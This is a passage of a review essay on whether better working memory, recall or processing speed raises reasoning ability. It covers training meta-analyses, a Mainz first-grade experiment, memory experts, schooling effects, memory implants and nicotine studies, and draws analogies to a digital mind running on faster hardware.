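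The critics also objected to passive control groups. In an earlier meta-analysis that Redick and colleagues cite, Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme found that memory training raised scores on nonverbal ability tests by 0.38 compared with people who did nothing, and by 0.00 compared with people who did another activity. There were only 10 to 12 comparisons of each kind, but expectation and effort would produce this pattern.

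In 2016, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme published a larger analysis, *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, which pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Hagemann and colleagues report that trained people gained about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised and about 0.3 on other memory tasks, but less than 0.1 on tests related to intelligence. This last gain was less than half of the 0.22 that would be expected if the correlation between working memory and intelligence were fully causal.

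Giovanni Sala and colleagues pooled 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 people in total, according to Gobet and Sala's summary. These covered video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games as well as memory training. The average far transfer was 0.12, or slightly under 2 IQ points. The average fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. For memory training, the corrected figure was between 0.00 and 0.02 in each of four groups: typical children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults.

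Gobet and Sala conclude that far-transfer effects "do not exist", which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. These analyses count outcomes other than reasoning, such as language, as far transfer, so averaging could hide a small effect on reasoning alone. Corrections for publication bias also depend on guesses about which results are missing, and neither Bogg and Lasecki nor Rodas and colleagues found signs of such bias in the studies they examined. But even the uncorrected 0.12 is well below 0.22.

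Rodas and colleagues give the most useful estimate for healthy adults because they measured memory and reasoning gains in much the same studies. They counted a memory gain only if the test differed from the training task and required both storage and processing. Memory improved by 0.18 standard deviations. Fluid intelligence, in 33 comparisons with 2,729 people, improved by 0.007 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.105 to 0.118. That range runs from a loss of 1.6 IQ points to a gain of 1.8.

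If the whole correlation of 0.72 were causal, a memory gain of 0.18 would raise reasoning by 0.13, slightly more than this range allows. If memory accounted for half of the correlation, the expected gain would be about 0.06, or 1 IQ point, which is well within the range. So the pooled experiments are evidence against the idea that reasoning follows memory closely and immediately. They cannot exclude a weaker effect, because training improves memory too little for such an effect to show clearly.

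Rodas and colleagues also checked whether the programs that improved memory most had improved reasoning most, and they had not. An extra standard deviation of memory gain went with only 0.135 standard deviations of extra reasoning gain. But the uncertainty interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so this analysis would probably have missed a moderate relationship. The memory gains were also estimated imprecisely, which tends to hide any link. Still, the result makes it look unlikely that reasoning gains match memory gains one for one.

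### Two years of practice

*Working memory training won't make you more intelligent* (Young, 2022) describes an experiment designed to meet the objection that these results came from only a few weeks of training. The participants were 225 German pupils who were about 14 at the start. Roughly half practised three memory tasks, including n-back, for an hour every two weeks, for a total of 40 hours over two years. They ended up much better than the control group at all three tasks, and a statistical analysis suggested that the improvement went beyond the individual tasks.

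The participants' intelligence did not improve detectably. According to a summary of the paper *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations on fluid intelligence and −0.10 on crystallized intelligence, and neither was significant. The researchers estimated each ability from several tests.

The study is too small to be definitive, although some readers of the summary called it that. Based on the published statistics, the true effect on fluid intelligence could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.32, a range that includes the 3 IQ points in the worked example. How much the result counts against a causal link depends on how much the pupils' working memory really grew. If it grew by half a standard deviation and the correlation is fully causal, fluid intelligence should have risen by 0.36, which is just outside the range. If the pupils mostly got better at three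 familiar tasks, the experiment did not add much capacity.

### Capacity or practice

The same doubt applies to all of this research. Rodas and colleagues found an average improvement of 1.14 standard deviations on tests almost identical to the trained task, six times the improvement on different memory tests. A larger working memory should help with both kinds of test, so most of the gain must come from skills specific to the task, such as the overwriting method that beginners at n-back can learn in two sessions.

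Memory tasks differ in what they measure. Redick and colleagues point out that n-back scores correlate only weakly with complex span scores, although both correlate with reasoning. Practising n-back might therefore improve a real ability without improving scores on a complex span task such as operation span. But n-back correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with span tasks, so an improvement in whatever n-back measures should have shown up in reasoning, and in these experiments it did not.

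It is harder to say what people learn instead. Redick and colleagues asked participants what they would advise a friend who was about to start the training. Some suggested grouping the items in threes, picturing the letter inside the square, or deliberately forgetting old items. The one person who reached 10-back mentioned grouping and picturing. But people who did badly reported much the same strategies as people who did well, so either the strategies did not explain the difference or people described them poorly. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* lists strategies that suit only certain tasks as one possible reason for the lack of far transfer. Another is that reasoning tests require other abilities that the training does not improve.

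In some experiments, training did not enlarge working memory. Guye and von Bastian (2017) gave 142 adults aged 65 to 80 either 25 sessions of memory training or the same amount of visual search. The evidence favoured no effect, even on memory tasks they had not practised. De Simoni and von Bastian (2018), in *Working Memory Updating and Binding Training*, tried to train particular mechanisms, including binding (the linking of items), which Chuderski considers central to fluid intelligence. They concluded that the training improved neither capacity nor the mechanisms expected to carry the benefit over to other tasks. Chuderski's prediction that practice with simple relations would raise fluid intelligence has therefore not been properly tested, because the practice did not strengthen binding.

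Null results of this kind don't show what a larger memory would do, so they are limited evidence about a digital mind that gets its memory from hardware. The few experiments in which memory improved on tasks unlike the trained ones are more informative. Redick and colleagues describe one with 56 people in which dual n-back training improved operation span but not matrix reasoning or verbal analogies. *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory* (Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka, 2017) reports a study of 69 children aged 8 to 10, in which ten training sessions improved memory but not intelligence scores. By the calculation above, neither experiment had much chance of detecting a gain of a few points.

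Even a real gain in working memory might not raise fluid intelligence. As Redick and colleagues note, about half of the variation in working memory is unrelated to fluid intelligence, and training might improve only the abilities that account for that half. For instance, a person might get better at keeping letters in order without getting better at seeing which parts of a problem belong together.

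Jaeggi and colleagues thought working memory training improved children's reasoning if the children got better at the trained task. In their experiment, they saw no overall effect on reasoning, but the children who had improved most at n-back also gained on the reasoning test. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* reports a similar experiment in which the researchers divided the trained children in the same way and found no such difference. Such comparisons can also mislead because the researchers did not assign children to improve, and those who tried harder at the training may also have tried harder at the final test.

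### A delayed gain in schoolchildren

The best evidence that memory training can improve reasoning comes from a large experiment in German primary schools. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) studied 572 first-graders, aged 6 to 7, in 31 classes in Mainz. The researchers randomly chose 15 classes for training and compared them with the other 16, within the same schools. For 25 school days, the trained classes spent about half an hour each morning on a commercial program that adjusted its difficulty to each child. The other classes had their usual lessons, mostly mathematics and German.

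The researchers tested the children before the training and three times afterwards. The table gives the trained children's advantage in standard deviations.

| Test | After 4–5 weeks | After 6 months | After 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for locations while processing | 0.40–0.46 | 0.40–0.46 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Geometry | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Raven's matrices, children's version | not significant | 0.24 | 0.24 |
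| Holding back an impulsive response | not significant | not significant | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic | not significant | not significant | not significant |

Memory improved at once and stayed better, while the benefits elsewhere took months to appear. The gain of 0.24 standard deviations on the matrices equals about 3.6 IQ points, which is a lot for twelve and a half hours of practice. Three years later, the trained children were also 16 percentage points more likely to enter Gymnasium, the academic track of secondary school. In the untrained classes, 86% of children whose mothers had a university degree entered Gymnasium, against 54% of the others, so the effect of five weeks of memory games seems to have been half as large as this social gap.

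Berger and colleagues think that better working memory helps children through what they learn afterwards. A child who can keep a shape in mind while rotating it gets more out of a geometry lesson, and what the child learns there makes the next lesson easier. The economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman have described skill formation in a similar way, with early skills adding to later ones and making later teaching more productive. In reading, the benefit could take time to appear. First-graders who are still working out single words have little use for a larger working memory, but once they can recognise words, they need it to hold a sentence together. The trained children had no advantage in reading at first and an advantage of 0.23 after a year, although the later result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

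This account resembles the mutual reinforcement model, in which memory helps reasoning only gradually. It fits the results better than the idea that memory is simply a bottleneck. If the correlation of 0.72 between memory and reasoning were entirely causal, a memory gain of 0.43 would have produced a reasoning gain of about 0.3 within weeks, but the researchers detected none that early. If memory were the bottleneck, the children with the weakest memory should also have gained the most. Those in the bottom quarter benefited about as much as everyone else, though differences between subgroups are hard to detect even in a sample this large.

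It is less certain that reasoning improved. Eight of the ten training exercises used locations and images rather than words, and the gains appeared where visual and spatial memory should help, in geometry and in Raven's matrices, a test made of coloured patterns. There was no gain in arithmetic or in a demanding verbal memory task. Raven's matrices were the only reasoning test, so children who had only become better at handling visual patterns would have produced the same result. Berger and colleagues warn that the gain does not extend to every aspect of fluid intelligence. It remained statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests that they preferred, but in the strictest version, which treats all the outcomes other than memory as one family, the chance of a gain this large without any real effect rises to between 11% and 14%.

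The control classes had ordinary lessons, which are demanding, and the trained children missed 25 of them, so the comparison was in one respect unfavourable to the training. The children did not know that they were in an experiment, and the people who tested them did not know who had been trained. But the trained classes also had computers, extra attention and a research assistant in the room, and their teachers knew about the training. Berger and colleagues argue that a placebo effect should have been strongest right after the training, whereas the effects they found grew. This is a good argument against a burst of motivation as the explanation, but a weaker one against a change in the class as a whole. Children in these schools usually keep the same classmates and teacher for four years, so a class that settles down to work a little better could pull further ahead each term. Berger and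 colleagues accept that such class effects may have contributed.

They also estimated that better working memory accounted for between half and two thirds of the gains in geometry, reading and matrices. But they randomised only the training, not the memory gain, so the estimate would include the effects of anything else that improved along with memory, such as concentration.

The school results also call for caution. The researchers have them for only 393 of the 572 children, because families had moved away or parents did not reply. About the same share was missing from both groups, and adjusting for the kinds of children who dropped out left the effect at 17 points. However, children in the same class are not independent of one another, and there were only 31 classes. When the researchers allowed for this more carefully, they got a range from about 2 to 29 points. The classes were also in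 other educational experiments at the time, which the analysis adjusts for. A benefit for schooling seems likely, but 16 points may well be an overestimate.

None of the large meta-analyses directly contradicts a delayed effect. Rodas and colleagues left out children and follow-up tests, and according to Berger and colleagues, most experiments with typical children follow them for only a few months. The two-year experiment with German teenagers is better evidence against a delayed effect, because any memory they gained in the first year had another year to help them learn, and no clear benefit appeared. But 14-year-olds can already read and calculate, whereas six-year-olds still have most of that learning ahead of them, so extra memory may help them with far more.

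## Better recall of facts and experiences

The first-graders in Mainz may have reasoned better after a year because a larger working memory had helped them learn more. If so, part of the benefit came from what they had stored in long-term memory, and better recall might itself help people reason. Better memory can mean several things. Compared with a classmate, a law student may have stored more cases, may retrieve the same cases more reliably in an exam, or may have organised them by legal principle, so that a new dispute brings the relevant ones to mind.

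### A tenfold digit span

In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) describe an undergraduate, SF, whom they paid to practise remembering digits for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. An experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. He began with average memory and intelligence for a college student. Over two years and about 250 hours of practice, the number of digits he could recall rose from 7 to about 80.

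For the first four days SF simply repeated the digits to himself, as most people do, and on the fourth he explained at some length that he had reached his limit. The next day he started turning digits into running times, and his span jumped. SF was a good long-distance runner who knew what counts as fast or slow over many distances, so 3492 became 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. On the 39th day he reached a new record of 22 digits, which he divided up like this:

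| Digits | What SF made of them |
|---|---|
| 4131 | 4:13.1 for the mile |
| 7784 | no running time |
| 0603 | 6:03 for the mile |
| 494 | no running time |
| 870 | no running time |
| 9462 | 9:46.2 for two miles |

The group 494 doesn't work as a time because 94 seconds is more than a minute. SF later remembered many such groups as ages, so that 896 became a very old man of 89.6.

Coding alone could not have taken SF to 80 digits. If he could hold seven groups of up to four digits each, his span would have stopped at 28. In practice he had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order, and he got stuck at about 18 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, explain how he got further. Before hearing a list, he decided how to divide it, for instance into two groups of four digits, two groups of three, and a last group that he kept repeating to himself.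 When there were too many groups of four to keep in order, he combined them into larger groups. Each place in this hierarchy then cued the running time he had put there. Chase and Ericsson call such a system a retrieval structure.

Another student had an equally elaborate code based on dates and times of day, in which 9365342 was 3 September 1965 at 3:42 pm. But she grouped the digits as they arrived instead of planning the groups, and never got much beyond 18. Chase and Ericsson taught SF's whole method to a second runner, who improved faster than SF had.

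Chase and Ericsson tested how much SF relied on coding digits as running times. When they gave him digits that did not form running times, his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7, even though he still converted some groups, remembering 564 as 6:04 (5 minutes 64 seconds). When every group formed a running time, his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

After three months of practice with digits, SF could still remember only about six consonants. He never coded more than five digits as one unit or kept more than four groups together. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory had not grown. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory within seconds and retrieve them later, and by the end he could recall over 90% of the digits from a whole session. *Can short-term memory be trained?* reaches the same conclusion about other people who have greatly increased their span. SF's gain stayed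 narrow because it relied on his knowledge of running times, which he could not apply to consonants or to the shapes in a matrix problem.

### People with exceptional memories

*Routes to remembering* (Maguire, Valentine and colleagues, 2002) compared ten men with outstanding memories, eight of them leading competitors at the World Memory Championships, with ten matched men who had no special memory skills. The memorisers had practised their techniques for 11 years on average. Nine of the ten used the method of loci, in which they imagined walking along a familiar route, placed an image of each item at a landmark, and later retraced the walk to recall the items.

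| Test | Memorisers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Digit span (population average 10) | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Matrix reasoning (population average 10) | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Estimated verbal IQ | 111 | 112 |
| Three-digit numbers recognised, out of 30 | 25.9 | 18.5 |
| Faces recognised, out of 30 | 27.6 | 25.7 |
| Snowflakes recognised, out of 30 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

The first two scales have a standard deviation of 3, so the memorisers' lead was equivalent to 24 IQ points in digit span but only 2.5 in reasoning. Because the groups were so small, the true difference in reasoning could be anywhere from about 5 points in the comparison group's favour to 10 in the memorisers'. Even their memory was exceptional only for certain material, and they had no advantage in remembering snowflakes, which are hard to put into words. Memory athletes also lose their car keys as often as anyone else, according to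 Stanford's *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say*, an account of a study in which Martin Dresler, Boris Konrad and colleagues trained ordinary people in memorisation techniques.

Memory athletes tend to be intelligent. In *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance*, Müller, Konrad and colleagues (2017) recruited gifted students and members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, as a comparison group for 23 of the world's top 50 memory athletes. Because the researchers matched the two groups on IQ, the study cannot show whether memory training affects reasoning. Intelligent people may be more likely to take up the sport.

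An experiment with ordinary children avoids some of this problem. In *Mental-Imagery-Based Mnemonic Training* (2022), Luan, Kawasaki and colleagues taught 27 Chinese twelve-year-olds over eight days to turn material into vivid mental images, and compared them with 27 others who did no training.

| Average score | Before | After the course | Three months after the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up words recalled (out of 56), trained | 10.4 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
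| Made-up words recalled (out of 56), untrained | 14.4 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Raven's matrices (out of 19), trained | 14.7 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Raven's matrices (out of 19), untrained | 13.3 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Recall doubled and kept improving, while matrix scores fell slightly in both groups. The children were not randomly assigned; those with eight free days got the training. A test of 19 problems could also easily miss a small gain. The result still fits SF's. The children had a better method for memorising, but matrix problems don't require memorising anything.

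Some people remember their own lives in extraordinary detail without using any technique. LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, studied 11 of them, after screening 115 people who believed they had this ability. The researchers picked ten random dates from each person's life and asked for the day of the week, a public event from around that time and something the person had done. The 11 scored 85% on average, against 8% for a comparison group. They also gave three times as many checkable details about events such as their first day at university, and almost all of those details were right.

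They did better on only some standard memory tests. They were much better at matching names to faces (9.7 points against 4.8) and recalled more of a short story (17.4 against 13.5). But they were not detectably better at repeating digits (11.9 against 10.8), redrawing an abstract design (21.1 against 20.7) or learning pairs of words (3.4 against 3.0). LePort and colleagues gave 13 tests, which covered memory, obsessional habits, handedness and depression, but not reasoning.

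Later work suggests that these people do not take in more than others. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) found that people with this ability recalled no more events from the previous week than others did. Their advantage appeared only with older memories, so they seem to lose fewer memories, or to lose access to fewer. One case hints that this helps with thinking about the future, though only one's own. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a review of 20 studies, describes a woman known as RS who imagined events in her own future in more detail than other people did, but who did no better at making up scenes unrelated to her life and repeated herself more.

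### Luria's mnemonist and Borges's Funes

Perfect recall might even make reasoning worse. The best-known evidence is *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's account of S., a man he studied for almost thirty years. S. could repeat long tables of numbers and lists of nonsense syllables, sometimes years after hearing them. When Luria gave him a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on, S. memorised it as a series of images and did not notice the pattern. He found abstract writing hard to follow because every word called up a picture, and he had trouble recognising faces because to him they kept changing.

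Jorge Luis Borges imagined a more extreme case in his story *Funes the Memorious* (1942). After a riding accident, Ireneo Funes remembers every leaf he has seen and every time he has seen it. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the same dog seen from the front at 3:15. The narrator suspects that Funes is not very good at thinking, because thinking means forgetting differences.

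The story reasonably suggests that abstraction requires ignoring details. To see that two matrix problems follow the same rule, for example, a person has to ignore that one uses circles and the other squares. But people can ignore a detail without forgetting it. A botanist may remember hundreds of individual oaks and still know what oaks have in common. Funes cannot do this because Borges wrote him that way, so the story is not evidence that perfect memory would harm a real person, only that it conceivably could.

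If S. was as Luria described him, an extraordinary memory does not guarantee a talent for finding patterns. His case is much weaker evidence that his memory caused his difficulties, because he also had strong synaesthesia, in which a sound or word sets off sensations of colour, taste or touch. These sensations could have both made things memorable and distracted him from their meaning. His skill at memorising numbers also does not prove that his memory was different in kind from other people's. Chase and Ericsson report that SF matched him on a table of 50 digits after six months of practice and clearly beat him after a year and a half. However, S. could memorise many other things too.

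The evidence from other people does not suggest that a good memory generally harms abstraction. The ten memorisers in London scored above the population average on matrix reasoning. They are an imperfect test because they chose what to memorise, while Funes remembered everything involuntarily. People with superior autobiographical memory are closer to him in this respect. In *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note that memories do not constantly flood these people, and propose that unusually strong mental control keeps unwanted memories out. If they are right, remembering everything need not be a burden for someone who can also choose what to bring to mind.

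Strengthening one kind of memory may also weaken another. London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets, do worse on some other memory tasks. Cambridge University Press' *superior memory does not come without a cost* (2017) suggests this could be because one part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is relatively small in their brains. That would be a trade-off between kinds of memory within a brain of fixed size, rather than between memory and reasoning.

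### Knowledge that helps with problems

Chess shows how stored knowledge can help with problem solving. After looking at a position for five seconds, a master can put nearly all 32 pieces back in place, as Chase and Ericsson report, while a novice remembers three or four. In 1973 Chase and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon found that most of this advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random. Masters know thousands of familiar arrangements, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and can remember several pieces as one chunk, but they don't have better memories for pieces in general. A chunk can also improve play by bringing to mind a plan or a good move.

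Knowledge can make up for a shortage of working memory. Suppose a problem requires someone to hold six things in mind, but they have room for only four. If they recognise three of the six as a familiar pattern, they can hold those three as one item, which leaves four items in total. They can then solve the problem with the same working memory.

In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a theory of long-term working memory, in which experts store information about the current task directly in long-term memory and keep only a few cues in mind for retrieving it, as SF did with his running times. Readers do something similar. Someone who puts down a novel to answer the phone can usually pick up the story again, although the conversation has replaced whatever was in working memory. *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* questions how much the theory explains, particularly its idea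 of a retrieval structure, and contrasts the theory with chunking. The disagreement matters little for the effect of memory on general ability, because both theories tie an expert's extra memory to what the expert knows.

This also limits the benefit. A chess master's chunks are useless for diagnosing an illness, and the meta-analyses that Gobet and Sala summarise found no reliable improvement in unrelated skills from learning chess. Knowledge helps with a new problem when the problem has familiar parts, so breadth of knowledge should matter a great deal. Someone who knew as much about medicine, law and engineering as the master knows about chess would recognise useful patterns in many more unfamiliar problems. Fluid intelligence tests do not measure most of this advantage because their designers try to exclude the effects of knowledge.

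### A year of school

Schooling gives people knowledge across many subjects, and it raises IQ scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies with over 600,000 participants, and *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that they found a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of education. These gains are large compared with those from memory training.

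Intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate its effect on intelligence. The better studies use differences in schooling caused by policy. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in some areas earlier than in others. More than 100,000 men later had their IQ tested at military conscription, aged about 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) reports that researchers compared areas and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling.

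The effect seems to shrink with age. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* lists the pooled estimates as 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of basic education and 1.2 for an extra year of higher education. The paper gives a reason to doubt the last figure. Studies of higher education usually compare people who had the same IQ score before some of them continued studying, but a single score is partly luck. Among 18-year-olds who score 110, those who go to university are more likely to have had a bad day when they took the test than those who leave education. When both groups take another test years later, the graduates will do better even if university taught them nothing that the test measures.

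If people score higher on IQ tests after more schooling, school may have improved their general ability or many separate skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary examined this in Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The data best fit a model in which education directly improved some specific skills but did not affect the general ability that all the tests draw on.

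Those specific skills can extend beyond facts. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, using school-entry cut-off dates to compare children of nearly the same age in different grades. More schooling improved fluid intelligence and working memory as well as crystallized intelligence. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests this could happen because knowledge supplies better strategies and familiarity with tests, and because years of lessons make pupils practise reasoning and holding things in mind. The two findings are compatible because a child can get better at matrix problems and at memory tasks through separate skills.

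If school improves enough separate skills, the result may look much like greater general ability in practice, and Legg and Hutter's measure would count it as a gain in intelligence. But schooling is weak evidence about the effect of better recall, because nobody has given one group of children the lessons and another only the facts. A pupil who learns algebra memorizes some rules but also spends hundreds of hours deciding which rule fits which problem, and that practice may produce most of the gain.

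### Memory implants

Implanted electrodes can improve recall in at least some patients without years of practice, but they have to act at the right moment or with the right pattern. Continuous high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often makes memory worse, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review. In the first human trial of a more selective device, researchers modelled how each patient's hippocampus encodes memories and used the model to choose the pattern of stimulation. Eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury then did about 35% better at recognising an item they had seen a little earlier. Roeder, She and colleagues have since tried to strengthen memory for particular features and categories of what patients see, as reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding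 and recall* (2024).

Another kind of device stimulates the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, only when its recordings suggest that the patient is failing to take something in. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) reported in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* that this helped patients remember. A later study, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, added a comparison with stimulation at random times. Patients recalled 10.4% more from word lists with well-timed stimulation than from lists without stimulation, and random stimulation produced no improvement. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it is likely but not certain that timing matters.

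All these results are scores on memory tasks, not reasoning tasks. The patients also had brain disorders that often damage memory, so the devices may have partly restored lost memory function rather than improved a healthy memory. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another 2026 review, describes current approaches as "still largely exploratory". Even a reliable implant would mainly help people remember what they had studied. A law student with one might remember every case she read, but she would still have to work out which cases applied to a new dispute.

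## Faster processing and more time in humans

Better hardware can give a digital mind more speed as well as more memory, but a mind can become faster in more than one way. Simple mental steps, such as recognising a letter or choosing which key to press, might take less time while everything else continues at the old pace. Or the whole mind might run faster, with seeing, reasoning, remembering and forgetting all sped up by the same factor. Nobody can speed up a whole human brain like this, but on many problems, giving an ordinary person more time has the same effect.

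Suppose P(t) is the chance that a person has solved a problem after t minutes of work. If their whole mind ran k times faster, they would do k minutes' worth of thinking in each minute, so their chance after t minutes would be P(k × t), the same as if they worked at normal speed for k times as long. Someone whose mind runs at double speed should therefore get the same score on a 20-minute matrix test as they would at normal speed in 40 minutes.

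Extra time can stand in for faster thinking only on an isolated problem, where the person has all the information at the start and nothing outside has to happen before they can finish. A driver who thinks twice as fast has more time to react when a child runs into the road, and nobody can give an ordinary driver that extra time. A biologist who thinks twice as fast still has to wait as long for cells to grow. The match also gets worse over long periods. Someone who spends ten years on a problem ages ten years and hears about ten years of other people's work, while someone who thinks ten times faster for one year gets only one year of each.

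Speeding up only the simple steps saves less time. If they take up 30% of the time a problem needs, doubling their speed saves 15%, and making them instantaneous would save only 30%. But quicker steps might also let someone do more with a partial result before it fades from memory. If it fades after four seconds, someone whose steps take a second each can fit in four, and someone whose steps take half a second can fit in eight. Giving the slower person another hour would not help, because the result would fade just as soon. Running the whole mind faster would not help either, because the forgetting would speed up too. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* mentions a theory of this kind, in which speed adds to working memory capacity because processing and rehearsal compete for the same limited time.

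### Why faster people score higher

Research on reaction time and IQ began in earnest in the 1970s, according to *Binet's Error*. The psychologist Arthur Jensen was one of its best-known advocates. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* describes his proposal that quick basic processes, such as taking in information and retrieving it from memory, contribute to the general ability behind all mental tests. Almost all measures of mental speed correlate with general intelligence, but *Scoring Alternatives* calls the correlations moderate. A correlation of 0.3 would mean that speed and intelligence share 9% of their variation, and a correlation of 0.5 would mean they share 25%. Working memory and fluid intelligence share about twice as much as that higher figure, on a middling estimate.

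Some of the correlation comes from the tests themselves. The Wechsler scale, one of the most widely used intelligence tests, counts processing speed as one of four parts of the total score, and many reasoning tests have time limits. The rest could have several causes. Mashburn (2023) contrasts speed with another popular explanation of differences in intelligence, the ability to focus and avoid distraction. Someone whose mind keeps wandering will be slower on average in a reaction-time task and will lose track of a matrix problem, even if their mental steps are as quick as anyone's.

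### Nicotine

The obvious experiment is to speed people up and then test their reasoning. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues tried this with nicotine in *Faster, but not smarter* (2018). Participants received nicotine through the skin in one condition and a placebo in the other, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The participants did the Sternberg task, memorising a short list of items and then deciding whether a given item was on it. The researchers measured reaction times and the timing of the P3, an electrical brain response that peaks a few tenths of a second after a person sees something relevant to the task.

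Nicotine shortened both, but it had no statistically significant effect on intelligence scores. Schubert and colleagues concluded that their results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggest that structural properties of the brain are a common cause of speed and intelligence.

The figures do not support such a firm conclusion. In *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference summary of the experiment, Schubert and colleagues report these results for 47 participants:

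| Measure | Chance of a difference this large without a real effect |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 2.6% |
| Timing of the P3 | 1.0% |
| Intelligence test score | 7.8% |

The intelligence result narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold. The difference in intelligence scores was more than three quarters as large as the difference in reaction times, when each is measured against the ordinary variation between one person's two sessions.

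The F statistics behind these percentages have no sign, so they don't show whether scores rose or fell on nicotine. If scores from the same person correlate at 0.8 across sessions, the difference was roughly 2.5 IQ points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If scores rose, the true gain could be anything from nothing to more than 5 points, which would be weak evidence in favour of speed. If they fell, the experiment would be evidence against a benefit, although nicotine might have harmed reasoning in some other way, for instance by making people feel sick.

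The experiment was also too small to detect the gain that a moderate correlation predicts. By the same conversion, nicotine improved reaction times by about 0.2 standard deviations. If speed and intelligence correlate at 0.3, and speed causes all of that correlation, intelligence should rise by

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations, or about 1 IQ point.

An experiment of this size has only about a 10% chance of detecting a 1-point gain. The true gain would have to be about 4 points for the experiment to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment is a better test of theories that tie intelligence very closely to the speed of the brain's responses. If the correlation were 0.8 and fully causal, the change in the P3 should have raised scores by about 3 points, and the experiment had a slightly better than even chance of detecting a gain of that size.

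An older experiment, *Smoking and raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994), did find that people scored significantly higher on the advanced version of Raven's matrices when they had smoked. Each person took the test in one session with smoking and one without. The researchers expected the improvement because nicotine had already improved several measures of processing speed. But people know whether they are smoking, so their expectations could have contributed.

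Withdrawal could also explain results like this. Grus and Hromatko (2019) point out in *Acute administration of nicotine does not enhance cognitive functions* that many early studies tested smokers who had gone without cigarettes for a while, then tested them again after smoking. The cigarette may only have brought them back to normal. In a 3-back task reported in *Double dissociation of working memory and attentional processes in smokers and non-smokers*, nicotine patches improved working memory in smokers who had been going without, but made non-smokers less accurate. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* (2010) dealt with this problem by pooling only studies of non-smokers and of smokers who had gone no more than two hours without tobacco.

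Grus and Hromatko avoided withdrawal effects by recruiting 22 people who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Participants did three tasks, took a break to smoke one cigarette or drink a glass of water, and did the tasks again. Two days later they repeated the procedure with the other option. The cigarette did not change their accuracy or speed, so the experiment cannot show how extra speed affects reasoning.

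Practice did make them faster. In one task, they judged whether a rotated letter was also a mirror image. They answered more quickly the second time, whether they had smoked or drunk water, but got no more answers right. They had up to ten seconds for each letter, so they could probably have finished in time at their old speed. If so, a shortage of time didn't cause their mistakes.

### Speed training in young adults

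Training can make people much faster at a task, but not necessarily faster in general. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2017) compared speed training, working memory training and no training in 76 adults whose average age was about 31. The speed group spent about 12 hours over six weeks playing three commercial games. In each game, shapes appeared one after another, and the player indicated as quickly as possible whether the current shape matched the previous one.

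The players cut their average reaction times on the three games by 279, 368 and 590 milliseconds between their first game and their last five. Yet they gained no more than the other two groups on any other test, including Raven's matrices, a second reasoning test, and the speed part of the Wechsler scale, which uses tasks such as searching for symbols. All three groups did better on both reasoning tests the second time, as people usually do when they retake a test. For most tests, the data were three to nine times more likely if training made no difference than if it did.

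As with n-back training, participants improved mainly at the tasks they practised. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few IQ points. The larger problem is that the training did not detectably raise processing speed outside the games, so the experiment could not test whether a general increase in speed improves reasoning. The Raven's test would have been a reasonable place to look for such a benefit because it was timed, with 20 minutes for 18 problems, or about 67 seconds each.

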